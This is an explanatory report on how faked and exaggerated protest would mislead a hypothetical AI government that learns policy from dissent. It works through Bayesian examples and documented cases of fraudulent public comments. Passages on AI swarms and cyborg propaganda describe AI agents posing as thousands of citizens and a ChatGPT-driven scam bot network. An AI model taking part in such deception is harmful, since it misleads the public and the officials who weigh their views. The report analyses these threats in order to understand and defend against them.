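# Faked and exaggerated protest against an AI government that learns from dissent

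## Why would anyone fake a protest at an AI that governs by learning what people want?

Many proposals for safe AI start from the idea that a machine should not be certain of its own goal. People cannot write down everything they care about, so in these proposals the machine infers its goal from what people choose, correct and object to. If such a system had authority over policy, protests such as a crowd outside a ministry or a week of angry posts would be evidence about whether a policy was hurting people. The system would change the policy once the evidence was strong enough. This report calls this hypothetical system the administrator.

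Nobody lives under such a government, though researchers have studied parts of the idea. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) analyses that question formally, and *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) reports an experiment with real people. Players in an online investment game decided whether to keep a sum of money or share it for collective benefit, and an AI system learned from their preferences how to pay out the shared revenue. Its scheme made up for unequal starting wealth, penalised free riders and won a majority vote against a scheme designed by human players. Only a game's winnings were at stake, whereas a government's decisions are worth far more to the people they affect, some of whom have the means to organise.

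If protest changes policy, a group can gain from the appearance of protest, and one that cannot raise a real crowd may find it easier to fake one. Manufactured protest is visible dissent whose apparent size, independence or origin is false, as with invented people, stolen names, paid crowds or hidden central direction. Strategic exaggeration is milder. Real people with a real interest overstate how many they are, how much a policy hurts them or how strongly they feel. Human officials have faced both. An AI administrator might increase the temptation, because organisers can plan around a system that responds to protest by a regular rule.

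### How a protest changes the administrator's estimate

The administrator does not know whether a given policy does serious harm, so it estimates the probability and updates that estimate on new evidence using Bayes' rule. Suppose a policy has a 20% chance of doing serious harm. A large protest has an 80% chance of occurring if the policy does this harm and a 10% chance if it does not, since some people will march against a harmless policy by mistake or for other reasons. Out of 100 such policies, 20 do serious harm, and 16 of those draw a protest. The other 80 do not, and 8 of those draw one. So 16 of the 24 policies that draw protests do serious harm, and seeing a protest raises the administrator's estimate from 20% to 67%. If its rule is to concede when the estimate is above 50%, the protest is enough to make it concede.

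Now suppose an organised group wants the policy gone whether or not it does harm. When there would otherwise be no protest, the group stages a protest half the time, and the administrator cannot tell it from a real one. Of the twenty harmful policies, sixteen draw a real protest as before and two draw a staged one, for a total of eighteen. Of the eighty harmless policies, eight draw a real protest and thirty-six a staged one, for a total of forty-four. Only 18 of the 62 protests, or 29%, are now against harmful policies. That is well below the administrator's threshold for acting, so if it knows about the group, it does nothing.

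This harms the real protesters. Before the group appeared, only four of the twenty harmful policies survived, the ones nobody marched against. Now all twenty survive. The administrator reasoned correctly in giving protests less weight once they became easy to fake, but honest protests now count for less too.

An administrator that knew nothing about the group would err in the opposite direction. It would still assume that every protest meant a 67% chance of harm, and would concede in 62 cases out of 100, 44 of them over policies that did no serious harm. Without the group, it would have conceded in 24 cases, eight of them wrongly.

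The result does not depend on a faking rate as high as half. On the same figures, the probability after a protest falls to 50% once the group stages one in about 12% of the quiet cases. A single group that stayed just below that rate would win every time it staged a protest, even if the administrator knew exactly how often it did so. Several groups that were each this careful would together push the rate over the limit, and none of them could fix this by stopping alone. One reason to fake a protest, then, is that the group that does it gets the gain and bears only part of the loss.

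In this example, faked protests don't make silence less informative. When the square is empty, the probability of harm is about 5% with or without the group, because the group makes quiet cases rarer by the same proportion whether or not the policy does harm. But the faked protests remove the evidence that could have overturned the status quo, which is the policy that stays in force if the administrator does nothing. This creates a second motive for faking protest, because someone who likes a harmful policy could gain by staging protests against it.

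This all depends on the 80% and 10% figures, which the administrator has to estimate. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) argues that any system that learns preferences needs built-in assumptions about how preferences relate to what it observes. In the paper's experiments, people who watched an agent make choices took into account how the agent planned, rather than assuming that it most valued whatever it chose most often. An administrator that judges preferences by counting protesters makes the kind of crude inference that those subjects avoided.

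*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that one line of research on learning from behaviour also assumes that the person being observed is "oblivious or indifferent to the learner". Someone who marches to influence the administrator is neither. This awareness does little damage when the machine serves only one person, because it aims at her good and she has little reason to mislead it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes that arrangement as a signalling game. The person privately knows her own tastes and sends a message to the machine, which then acts.

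That harmony ends when a second person arrives with different interests. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) modelled a machine that watches many people act, infers what each of them wants, and then maximises some total of their welfare, such as the sum. Because each person cares about her own welfare rather than the total, she has what they call a "perverse incentive" to misrepresent her preferences. They also adapted a theorem about voting that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. If people care far more about what the machine will do later than about what they themselves do while it watches, a deterministic rule can give everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if it limits the possible results to two or lets one person choose.

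They also ran a small simulation in which two simulated people walked across a grid of thirty squares and a machine learned one set of preferences from both paths. When the first person's preferences overlapped with the second's, the second did best by walking the path she liked. When the first wanted something that didn't interest the second, the second did better by walking a distorted path that pulled the machine's estimate towards her own preferences. No humans took part, so the simulation shows that exaggeration can help someone but not how often people would try it.

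The theorem's exception for choices between two results helps when a fixed set of people each get one say, as in a majority vote. The administrator also chooses between two results, keeping a policy or conceding, but protest doesn't limit each person to one say. One person can turn up ten times under ten names, and the model of Fickinger and colleagues takes the number of people as given, so it doesn't deal with people who do not exist. The model does offer some encouragement, because fewer situations reward a person for lying when she has to live with a worse choice while the machine watches. A march takes a day of each marcher's time, whereas an extra account may take its operator almost no effort.

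### What can be false about a protest

A protest can include fake participants, which computer scientists call sybils. A sybil is an identity that is counted as a person but is not a distinct, eligible person. It may be a bot, or the name of a real person who never saw the petition it appears on. After a political rally in Kirkland Lake, Ontario, in July 2024, hundreds of accounts on X claimed to have been there, and their wording was so similar that the Canadian Digital Media Research Network investigated. Those posts expressed support, but the same method works equally well for a protest. In the worked example, fake participants are the simplest way to fill the square on a quiet day.

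Real people can be paid to protest about something that hasn't harmed them. Someone paid to attend passes any identity check, but her presence shows only that she was paid enough. Payment makes protest weaker evidence of harm, because it raises the chance of a protest against a harmless policy and does much less to raise the chance of one against a harmful policy, which is already high. Hiring protesters is also getting easier. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) cites RentAHuman.ai, a platform where people take on tasks that an AI system directs and pays for, so the person contributes only a credible identity.

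Whether protests are independent is harder to see than how many people march, and it can matter as much to an administrator that reasons by probability. Suppose two groups have no contact with each other, and each protests with the same 80% and 10% chances as before. If both protest, their combined evidence raises the probability of harm from 20% to 94%. But if the second group marches whenever the first one's organisers tell it to, its protest adds no evidence, and the probability should be only 67%. An administrator that mistook the two groups for independent would still arrive at 94%, even if every marcher was real and nobody had lied about her views. Astroturfing, which means presenting a centrally organised campaign as a spontaneous popular movement, exploits this mistake. Coordination can have other causes, however, and *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence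 of coordinated behavior* (2026), a study of campaigns on social networks, warns that not every coordinated pattern is the result of manipulation.

Finally, people can exaggerate how strongly they feel. For example, a bypass might give drivers 12 units of welfare and take 10 from the people living beside it. An administrator that adds up welfare should build it. If the residents act as though they would lose 15, the total becomes negative and the administrator does not build the road. Drivers who foresee this have a reason to act as though they would gain 20, and a resident who reports her true loss then gets less weight than a neighbour who exaggerates. Identity checks would not help, because everyone involved is a real participant.

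### Real people, machine-written messages

Kunst and colleagues sort online influence into four categories, based on whether the identity behind a message is real and whether a person or a central system wrote the words.

| | Invented identity | Verified person |
|---|---|---|
| **Software composes the message** | Bot nets: automated scripts behind made-up accounts | Cyborg propaganda: real citizens post text that a central system generated |
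| **A human being composes the message** | Troll farms: staff write for fake personas | Grassroots action: citizens post their own words |

Three of the cells are familiar. The paper is about the top right one, "cyborg propaganda", which is its term for the synchronised spread of machine-written messages through large numbers of verified human accounts. It opens with an imagined case in which a campaign app notifies five thousand people that their side is losing ground in the argument over a tax bill. Each person opens the app, finds a caption written to suit their background and tone, and posts it with two taps. The topic is trending within minutes, and onlookers see five thousand citizens of all sorts who seem to have reached the same opinion.

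The process behind such a scene is a loop. Software monitors social media for shifts in opinion and flags them to an organiser, who issues one instruction, such as to oppose the bill. A language model then uses each participant's posting history, vocabulary and rhythm to write thousands of versions, some as formal arguments and others as casual complaints. Participants approve and post them, sometimes for points or money. The software measures which versions did well, and the organiser adjusts the next instruction. Some operators also ask participants to report the political leanings of friends and neighbours, because people willing to lend their accounts are now the scarce resource. In older astroturfing, posting more copies of a text made the campaign easier to detect. Machine paraphrase mostly removes that problem at almost no extra cost per message.

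Tools for organising and writing political comments have already been used. Act.IL, an app that directed volunteers to amplify political messages, ran until 2022. LogiVote, an Israeli company, sells campaigns a tool that writes a different comment for each user, and Kunst and colleagues cite reporting that confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. The Catch's *How AI, Disinformation Distorts News and Politics* reports that users copy and paste the comments in defence of the candidate, and that the company's founder calls the product "real democracy". Kunst and colleagues also draw on companies' sales material, which they treat as a record of what firms claim they can do. They do not contend that any particular campaign has changed public opinion, and they describe the research on that question as contested.

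The matrix leaves out two of the four kinds of falsehood. A paid marcher with a hand-lettered sign would count as grassroots, and so would the resident who overstates how much the bypass harms her. The matrix also focuses on authorship, although according to the paper itself, the audience is deceived about the source and independence of what it sees. A person who uses a chatbot to tidy her own complaint has posted synthetic text but deceived nobody about its source or independence.

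### AI swarms

Bot nets may develop into AI swarms. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in January 2026, defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories, coordinate towards shared objectives while varying tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms react, need very little human supervision, and can work across several platforms. An older bot net repeats a slogan on schedule, but a swarm could pose as a few thousand neighbours for months, with jobs, grudges and opinions about football, and then turn them all against a policy in the same week.

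A swarm can also learn which messages work. Schroeder and colleagues expect that, with enough feedback, swarms could run millions of tiny trials and spread the most successful messages at machine speed. They are describing swarms that target social media users. Extending this to an AI administrator is speculative, but one that responded to protest by a stable rule would give a swarm a clearer signal than a human audience does.

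Opinions differ on how near this is. Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist at Indiana University who co-wrote the article, said in Salon that the threat is no longer theoretical and that his group's evidence suggests such tactics are already in use. In 2023 the group found a network of more than a thousand accounts that promoted cryptocurrency scams with text from ChatGPT and held realistic conversations with each other. The group detected it only because its makers had failed to filter out messages in which the model refused a request. A later paper by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms conduct influence operations at scale.

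The disagreement shrinks once "swarm" has a fixed meaning, and the later paper defines four levels. At the first, people use AI to write, translate or vary messages. At the second, humans still largely direct coordinated synthetic personas. At the third, agents change messages and targets in response to engagement, with less supervision, and at the fourth they revise their own intermediate goals. Menczer's network looks like the second level. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in data from the 2024 American presidential election, which also fits the lower levels. Evidence for the top level is missing, but it might be missing even if such swarms existed. Live Science's *Next-generation AI 'swarms' will invade social media by mimicking human behavior* noted that they would be hard to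 detect, so nobody knows how widely they have been deployed. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed operations to come first, with humans supplying judgement, local knowledge and accounts while machines supply volume, so cyborg propaganda and swarms may arrive in the same campaign. *IO Factory* (2026), a simulation of AI-run influence campaigns, observes that the visible parts of such a campaign could include a real person repeating a message.

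Most of the debate about these campaigns concerns whether they change minds, and the evidence on that is thin. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran its Twitter operation in 2016, one percent of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, still considers it an open question whether AI-assisted foreign campaigns influence public opinion, even though AI can improve their quantity and quality. This is some reassurance to voters but very little to an AI administrator that treats dissent as evidence, because a campaign aimed at it only has to pass for a large number of people, whether or not it persuades anyone.

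Human institutions already run this risk when they use social media to gauge public opinion. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, writing about African politics, warn that journalists, election monitors and policymakers may mistake a synthetic consensus among the minority who are online for national opinion. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, so an AI administrator that listened mainly online would have a skewed sample there even if no one faked anything.

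### When is an organised protest still genuine?

Every large movement is organised. Someone picks the date, hires the coaches, prints the placards and writes the chant, and protests that nobody organises are usually small. If central direction alone made a protest fake, the administrator could ignore every march big enough to matter. The line between genuine and fake protest must therefore fall somewhere within organised protest, and Kunst and colleagues set out two opposed views of where.

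On the first view, a person who posts a machine-written message on command is a "cognitive proxy". She keeps the right to say yes or no but gives up composing what she says, and then thinking about it, until her only part in politics is to approve things. Crowds can judge well when their members judge separately, and a crowd that relays one organiser's line loses that advantage. On this view, the wrong may lie mainly in a hidden organiser presenting a campaign as the will of the public. The use of AI is not the basis of the objection, since ordinary people now draft all sorts of things with its help.

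The second view starts from people's reasons for joining. For example, when scattered residents sincerely oppose a company's plans for their area, paid advertising and influencers with large followings drown out their individual posts. By pooling their attention, the residents do what workers do in a trade union, and giving up their own wording may be sensible if it gives them a chance of being heard. AI drafting helps people who lack the education to put their views persuasively, and they can edit the draft before it goes out. Coordination also makes people harder to punish under an authoritarian government, which can easily punish the first person to speak out but not thousands who post in the same minute.

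Kunst and colleagues argue that the second of these views is credible only if four conditions hold together: poor and scattered groups can use the tools on terms equivalent to those of rich ones; participants can see who issues and funds the instruction; participants can substantially alter the text; and the operator is identifiable and has the same disclosure duties as other political spenders. In their analysis, commercial systems meet none of these conditions. The union comparison supports them on disclosure, because a union openly speaks for its members, its rough size is public, and employers bargain with it on that basis.

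An administrator can learn from a protest both how likely a policy is to be doing harm and how many people object to it. Independence matters a great deal to the first question, because five thousand people who repeat one organiser's claim may add little evidence beyond what the organiser would have provided alone. But if five thousand residents truly object to the road, they all count as objectors, no matter who wrote their posts. An administrator that kept the two questions separate could count every resident as an interested party and count their shared argument once. Some of the quarrel over cyborg propaganda comes from confusing the two questions.

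That suggests four working tests for whether a participant in a protest should count.

- **A distinct person.** One eligible human being stands behind the participation, and the administrator counts her once.
- **Informed consent.** She knows that her name, account or presence is in use, and what for.
- **Disclosed direction.** If somebody else chooses the words, the target or the timing, the public can find out who that is and who pays.
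- **A real stake.** The outcome matters to her apart from any reward for turning up.

A union march passes all of these tests, even if every placard is identical. A bot fails because it isn't a distinct person, and a stolen name fails because its owner didn't consent. A rented crowd fails on stake, and usually on disclosure as well. The user of a campaign app like the one in the tax bill story is a distinct person who probably cares about the bill. She has consented to something, though perhaps without reading it closely, but the direction behind the campaign is hidden from view. Failing only the disclosure test is a reason to treat her and the other users as one organised body with many members, and it would be too harsh to disregard her entirely.

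The tests define what the administrator should want to count, though it may not be possible to apply them reliably to a crowd of strangers. Even as definitions, they leave hard cases. A student who marches against a pension cut that will never affect her has a stake if caring about other people is enough. It probably should be, since otherwise the test would exclude people who protest in solidarity. A coach ticket and a sandwich do not buy a marcher's opinion, but a day's wages might, and there is no obvious point between them at which reimbursement becomes hire. Disclosure can also be dangerous, because protesters may have good reason to hide their organisers' names from a government, and the administrator is one. Under a weaker test, organisers would reveal that a campaign is coordinated and roughly how many people it directs, but not who leads it. This would protect them but be easier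 to fake.

The four tests leave out one of the conditions that Kunst and colleagues set, equal access to the tools. A rich organisation with willing members, full disclosure and the best software would pass all four and could still drown out a poorer one. Inspecting a single protest can't reveal this inequality, because equal access is a property of the whole contest. Strategic exaggeration also passes the tests. The residents beside the bypass are distinct, consenting and open about their committee, and they have a real stake, but they said 15 where the truth was 10.

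## Has faked or exaggerated public pressure changed real decisions?

Campaigners have sent governments millions of fake messages from the public, and in at least one recent case a possibly fake campaign may have helped defeat a regulation. Nobody has proved that it did, because that would require knowing what officials would have decided without the campaign. In each of the best-documented cases, another factor favored the same outcome.

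The evidence is about human officials, and most of it comes from American rulemaking, which leaves a public record. Before a US federal agency makes or changes a regulation, it publishes a proposal and invites anyone to comment. It must consider the comments and answer the significant ones before it issues the final rule. Many state and local bodies also take written comments. Commenting is a much milder form of dissent than marching, but officials reading the comments, like the AI administrator, have to work out how many people really object and how strongly.

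### The net neutrality comments of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, moved to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, a record. In May 2021 the office of New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

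The fakes came from both sides. According to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, a campaign funded by the broadband industry generated more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal and half a million fake letters to Congress. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments against repeal. Investigators could not trace a further 1.6 million comments against repeal, many of which gave postal addresses outside the United States. Together, that makes about 9.3 million fakes against repeal.

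The industry spent $4.2 million through Broadband for America, a non-profit it funds, according to James's report as quoted in Law & Crime, though press accounts of the amount vary. The campaign hired "lead generators", firms that collect and sell people's contact details. Nearly 80% of the comments were supposed to come from people who saw an appeal to oppose net neutrality next to the offer of a reward, such as discounted children's films or a free trial of a male enhancement product, and gave their details in return for the reward. The rest were supposed to come through online advertisements.

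The firms used a simpler method. Jeremy Singer-Vine's BuzzFeed News article *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* describes a small advertising company in California that claimed its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment. It had copied about 1.4 million of the names from records that hackers stole and dumped online, and most of the others from a list it had supplied for an earlier FCC proceeding. Another comment used the name of a man from Nassau County, New York, who had been dead for seven years.

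Three of the lead generators settled with James's office for a total of $4.4 million. Her investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm had direct knowledge of the fraud, so they did not find that the companies had broken New York law. They did criticise the organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's part in the campaign. A funder can apparently order real supporters and receive invented ones without ever asking whether they are real. Contractors paid for a quantity of names have a reason to invent them. An administrator that asked an organiser whether a campaign was genuine might therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

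The FCC did repeal the rules, but the fake comments probably weren't the reason. Its chairman, Ajit Pai, already supported repeal, and the industry used the comments to make a likely decision easier to defend. In internal documents, the industry described them as a way to give him "volume and intellectual cover", and one executive, a former FCC chairman, wrote that Pai should be able to talk about how many comments backed his position. A larger number of fake comments opposing repeal failed to stop it.

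*Do fake online comments pose a threat to regulatory policymaking?* (Handan-Nader, 2022) used a search algorithm and a neural language model to trace which comments the FCC had drawn on. Fakes outnumbered other comments three to one, but the paper found that the regulators could still cite much of the relevant information in the docket because they relied on interest groups for it, as they long had. Handan-Nader thinks the fakes may, however, have distorted what the mass campaigns revealed about how many people had mobilised. The FCC could still learn what was wrong with its proposal, which was enough for a regulator that has to justify its rules with evidence, but an administrator that learns from protest also wants to know how many people object.

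*Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, calls the alarm over fake comments overwrought and blames a misconception of what rulemaking is, while accepting that such comments have no merit. Brookings' *Net neutrality debate exposes weaknesses of public comment system* notes that agencies do not decide by the number of comments for and against, and quotes official advice that "a single, well-supported comment may carry more weight than a thousand form letters". Fake comments sent in bulk should therefore achieve little at bodies that follow this advice, but that is no reassurance about bodies that don't.

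### Twenty thousand emails in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules meant to shift sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electricity. The rules would have set manufacturers a target of 30% of sales from electric heat pumps by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and charged them a fee on each gas appliance they sold. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. The proposal drew more than 20,000 emails in opposition, while an item on the board's agenda usually draws fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the rules seven to five.

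Most of what the public knows about the emails comes from a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, which appears in Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Klink did not say who paid. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the local gas utility. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said it had contacted more than half a million people from its database to get the emails.

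The headline calls the comments AI-generated, but Clevinger later denied using AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. A Sierra Club campaigner says he doesn't believe the denial. To judge how much opposition there was, it matters more whether the people named on the emails agreed to send them, which the district tried to find out.

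Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the district's staff contacted 172 of those people and five replied. Two said they had sent the emails and three said they knew nothing about them. Assuming the 172 were typical of the whole batch, under 2% of the emails, or about 350, would be false if everyone who stayed silent had really written in, and almost 99% would be false if none of them had. The check fits either possibility, and the district said it could draw no definitive conclusion. Silence is hard to interpret because genuine signatories often ignore official emails, and people who don't exist can't answer them. The Wall Street Journal did the same kind of check on a far larger scale for *Millions of People Post Comments on Federal Regulations. Many Are Fake*. It sent surveys to nearly a million people, mostly names from the FCC docket, and nearly 7,800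 replied that comments in their names were fake. The replies showed that the practice was widespread but, like the district's check, gave only a minimum number of fakes.

Several of the South Coast emails came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. One email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written.

People inside the agency told the *Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Klink said that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he said so in a sponsored article, and as a consultant he gains from a reputation for winning. His claim is still plausible, because two members voting the other way would have reversed the result.

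However, the board had several other reasons to hesitate. In 2023, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. In the weeks before the vote, the US attorney in Los Angeles warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of the opponents worried about the cost of refitting their homes. Klink counts almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents. Nobody can isolate the effect of the emails without knowing how each member decided, and the district's spokeswoman would not comment on the emails' influence.

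Some of those causes were also connected. Klink said the emails were part of a larger outreach effort that included the local governments. Takemura reports that the gas utility and its allies had encouraged mayors to write letters, testify and pass resolutions against the rules. A board member who saw a full inbox and a stack of town resolutions might have taken them as two independent signs of public anger. The administrator in the earlier example made the same error when it treated two marches with the same organisers as separate evidence.

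Similar doubts have arisen elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, which CiviClick had helped to produce, and found that the supposed senders had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people named on comments against air-quality rules, submitted through a different company, Speak4, denied sending them. Nastri's agency is considering a secure portal for comments. When Takemura wrote in spring 2026, campaigners were asking prosecutors to investigate the South Coast emails, and no formal inquiry had begun.

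### A few dozen false names in Ohio

A case from Ohio involved far fewer fakes. Open Road Renewables wanted to build a 94-megawatt solar farm in Morrow County for about $98 million. *Are Faked Public Comments About To Tank An Ohio Solar Farm?* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Doug Herling, a vice president of the company, read the public comments before the hearing and found at least 34 whose authors had apparently given false names or lied about living in the county, as well as dozens of anonymous ones. On 19 March 2026 the Ohio Power Siting Board, which licenses energy projects, refused the permit. Solar Builder's *Did fake public comments cancel a 94 MW Ohio solar project?* raised the possibility that many fabricated comments had swayed the board.

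Kowalski's *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* reports that the board acknowledged concerns about suspect comments but ruled that substantial opposition existed regardless. This was a reasonable approach, because an official who can't stop fakes from arriving can still set aside the doubtful ones and check whether the conclusion holds without them. It is open to dispute whether the board's conclusion did. By the developer's count, once duplicate, anonymous and unverifiable comments were removed, nearly half of those from nearby towns supported the project. Ohio Citizen Action's *Fake Comments Are Threatening a $98 Million Ohio Solar Project* claims that more than 78% of legitimate commenters did. Both figures come from supporters of the solar farm.

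Local governments' positions seem to have mattered more than the comments. For several years, the board and its staff had opposed solar farms whenever all the nearby local governments did. The county commissioners and two townships opposed this one, but a third township, Cardington, was neutral, so the staff recommended approval in early December. Then one Cardington trustee changed his position because the staff report "did not set well with him". The trustees voted two to one to oppose the project, and in January the staff reversed their recommendation. Kowalski does not link the trustee's change of mind to the false names.

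Under that practice, a single vote on a township board could count for more than any number of comments, real or fake. Someone who wanted to block the solar farm and understood how the staff decided would have done better to try to influence one trustee than to invent 34 residents. If an administrator followed a regular rule, manipulators would likewise target whatever the rule depended on, which might not be the size of the crowd.

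### When real people learn that trouble pays

Real people who exaggerate are harder to condemn than people who invent names. The best-known evidence of exaggeration comes from China, where people can take complaints to government offices in writing or in person through the *xinfang* ("letters and visits") system. The political scientist Xi Chen studied the system in *Social Protest and Contentious Authoritarianism in China* (2012), mainly through government records and interviews in Hunan province. Chinese petitioners have a saying that a big disturbance brings a big solution, a small disturbance a small one, and no disturbance none. Chen describes petitioners who used the official channel but made as much trouble as officials would tolerate. They arrived in crowds when the regulations called for a few representatives, and some blocked gates or roads.

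The saying describes a rule under which officials concede more to bigger disturbances. People with a small grievance then gain by making a big disturbance, and officials must guess how much of the noise comes from the grievance. The incentive was stronger because officials' superiors judged them partly on how many petitioners from their area travelled to higher levels of government. Ching Kwan Lee and Yonghong Zhang, in *The Power of Instability* (2013), describe local officials who paid protesters to restore calm.

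The last part of the saying counts in the petitioners' favour. If officials ignore quiet complaints, people with serious grievances have to make a noise, and the officials are as much to blame as the petitioners. Giving small complaints a fair hearing could reduce this kind of exaggeration, whereas simply discounting loud ones would leave honest petitioners with no way to get a response.

Beijing's 12345 complaint hotline creates such incentives through numerical rankings. Since 2019 the city has ranked its subdistricts on whether they respond to complaints, solve the problem and satisfy the caller. Because an ordinary resident can affect an official's standing, offices have a strong reason to mend the lift or clear the rubbish. A caller with an unreasonable demand also has a reason to keep ringing and say she is dissatisfied. The ranking rules can therefore reward exaggeration, but we can't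 tell from them how many callers exaggerate. Of the human systems described here, the hotline is probably the closest to an AI administrator, because it uses a regular scoring rule to turn many small complaints into pressure on policy.

### How much weight officials give to numbers

If the volume of comments reliably moved officials, large campaigns would get their way more often than small ones. *Lost in the Flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, published 2022) looked for that pattern in 1,049 mass comment campaigns at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The campaigns concerned 22 regulations that the agency proposed and completed between 2012 and the end of the Obama administration. In each one, an organisation sponsored identical or nearly identical comments that its supporters sent in. The study measured the effect of large numbers of comments, which is the effect fakers hope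 to achieve, but it did not examine faked comments.

The agency's published responses mentioned 81% of the campaigns and 79% of the detailed comments from companies and organisations, but they mentioned the average detailed comment 14 times and the average campaign three times. The researchers also compared the changes that commenters asked for with those the agency made in its final rules, on up to five points, such as how strict the standards were and when they took effect. Detailed comments matched on 42% of the points and campaigns on 26%. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the length of the comments and for whether the sender was a regulated business or a group that stood to benefit from regulation.

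The size of a campaign made no detectable difference. Half the campaigns had 285 submissions or fewer, and the average was 8,083. The correlation between the number of submissions and either measure of success was 0.01. These figures give no sign that inventing more supporters would have helped a campaign. However, the study covers one agency under one president, and a correlation can't rule out that a mass campaign occasionally worked. Balla and colleagues cite the FCC's retreat from a 2014 proposal to let internet providers sell faster access, a retreat that other researchers attribute to mass campaigns.

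They also describe a case similar to the plan for Ajit Pai. In 2015 the head of the EPA, Gina McCarthy, defended a proposed water regulation before the Senate by pointing out that it had received over a million comments, 87.1% of them supportive. About 90% of the comments had come from organised campaigns, mostly by environmental groups. Whether or not the comments had influenced her agency, she used their number to persuade the politicians who oversaw it.

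Mass participation may therefore influence decisions indirectly, through legislators. *Policy Influence*, a study of lobbying in American rulemaking, argues against comparing form letters with technical comments, because the same organisation often produces both. At the Sierra Club, for example, lawyers write the technical comments and the digital team organises the form letters. The study instead follows whole coalitions and asks whether each got the policy it wanted. It found little evidence that public pressure directly raised a coalition's chances. But members of Congress were more likely to intervene when groups had mobilised the public, and coalitions that brought in more legislators did better. Cause and effect are hard to establish, because groups may choose when to mobilise based on how likely they think they are to win. Public interest coalitions ran most of the mass campaigns,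 but legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions.

These findings are weaker evidence about an AI administrator than they seem. American agencies resist floods of comments largely because the law requires them to justify rules with evidence and reasons, which form letters don't provide. Their robustness comes from low responsiveness to the number of comments. An AI administrator could copy them, but it would no longer learn how many people object, which is part of the purpose of listening to protest.

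Legislators have more reason to care how many people write to them, since those people also vote. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether machine-written letters could pass as constituents' letters in a 2020 experiment, published as *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023). They sent more than 7,000 state legislators about 32,000 emails, some written by students and the rest by GPT-3, a language model of the time. The response rate for the machine-written emails was less than two percentage points lower than for the students' emails.

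The experiment measured replies to emails, which show attention but not influence over votes on bills. It also used GPT-3, which is now several generations old, though its main result has held up well enough as a warning. *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a draft report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, came to a similar view of rulemaking, where officials can find it difficult to tell computer-generated comments from others.

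### What happens when software reads the comments

At least seven US federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse comments, which makes the evidence somewhat closer to the case of an AI administrator. In *DOCKET*, the largest study of language models in this setting, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) assembled 42.3 million public comments from 44 agencies over ten years, along with the regulations the comments addressed. They used language models to match commenters' claims with the agencies' replies and changes.

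Their data suggest that agencies respond to the content of comments. Where an agency had modified a provision, about 11% of the matched comments had wording that went directly into the final rule. Where it had added a provision, the figure was 26%. A language model made these judgements, and human reviewers agreed with 80% of a sample of 51. If agencies do respond to content, someone trying to manipulate one might achieve more with a single plausible technical submission containing false evidence than with a million comments under stolen names, and the submission would not look like a mass campaign.

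DOCKETBench, the benchmark built on these data, tests whether AI can write what the public would have written, rather than whether it can digest comments. The researchers gave language models proposed rules from 558 proceedings, asked how each rule should change, and compared the answers with what real commenters had said. Newer systems have since overtaken all the models tested, which included GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and two of Meta's Llama models.

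Between 65% and 82% of the models' styles and ways of framing an argument matched those of some human commenter, but only 18% to 30% of their claims did. Most models' comments agreed most often with those from government and least often with those from labour unions. The models' comments also opposed proposals much less often. About 30% of human claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 5% of GPT-5-mini's. When the researchers told a model to write as a particular group, such as a union, its stance changed much more than the substance of its arguments.

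Spangher and colleagues worry that a tool with the same habits would summarise a hundred thousand comments as a set of procedural points, leaving an agency with only what a typical lawyer would have said. They did not measure this, and a model that writes timid comments might still summarise angry ones accurately. If the habits did carry over, an administrator that relied on such a model would underestimate real opposition even if nobody faked any.

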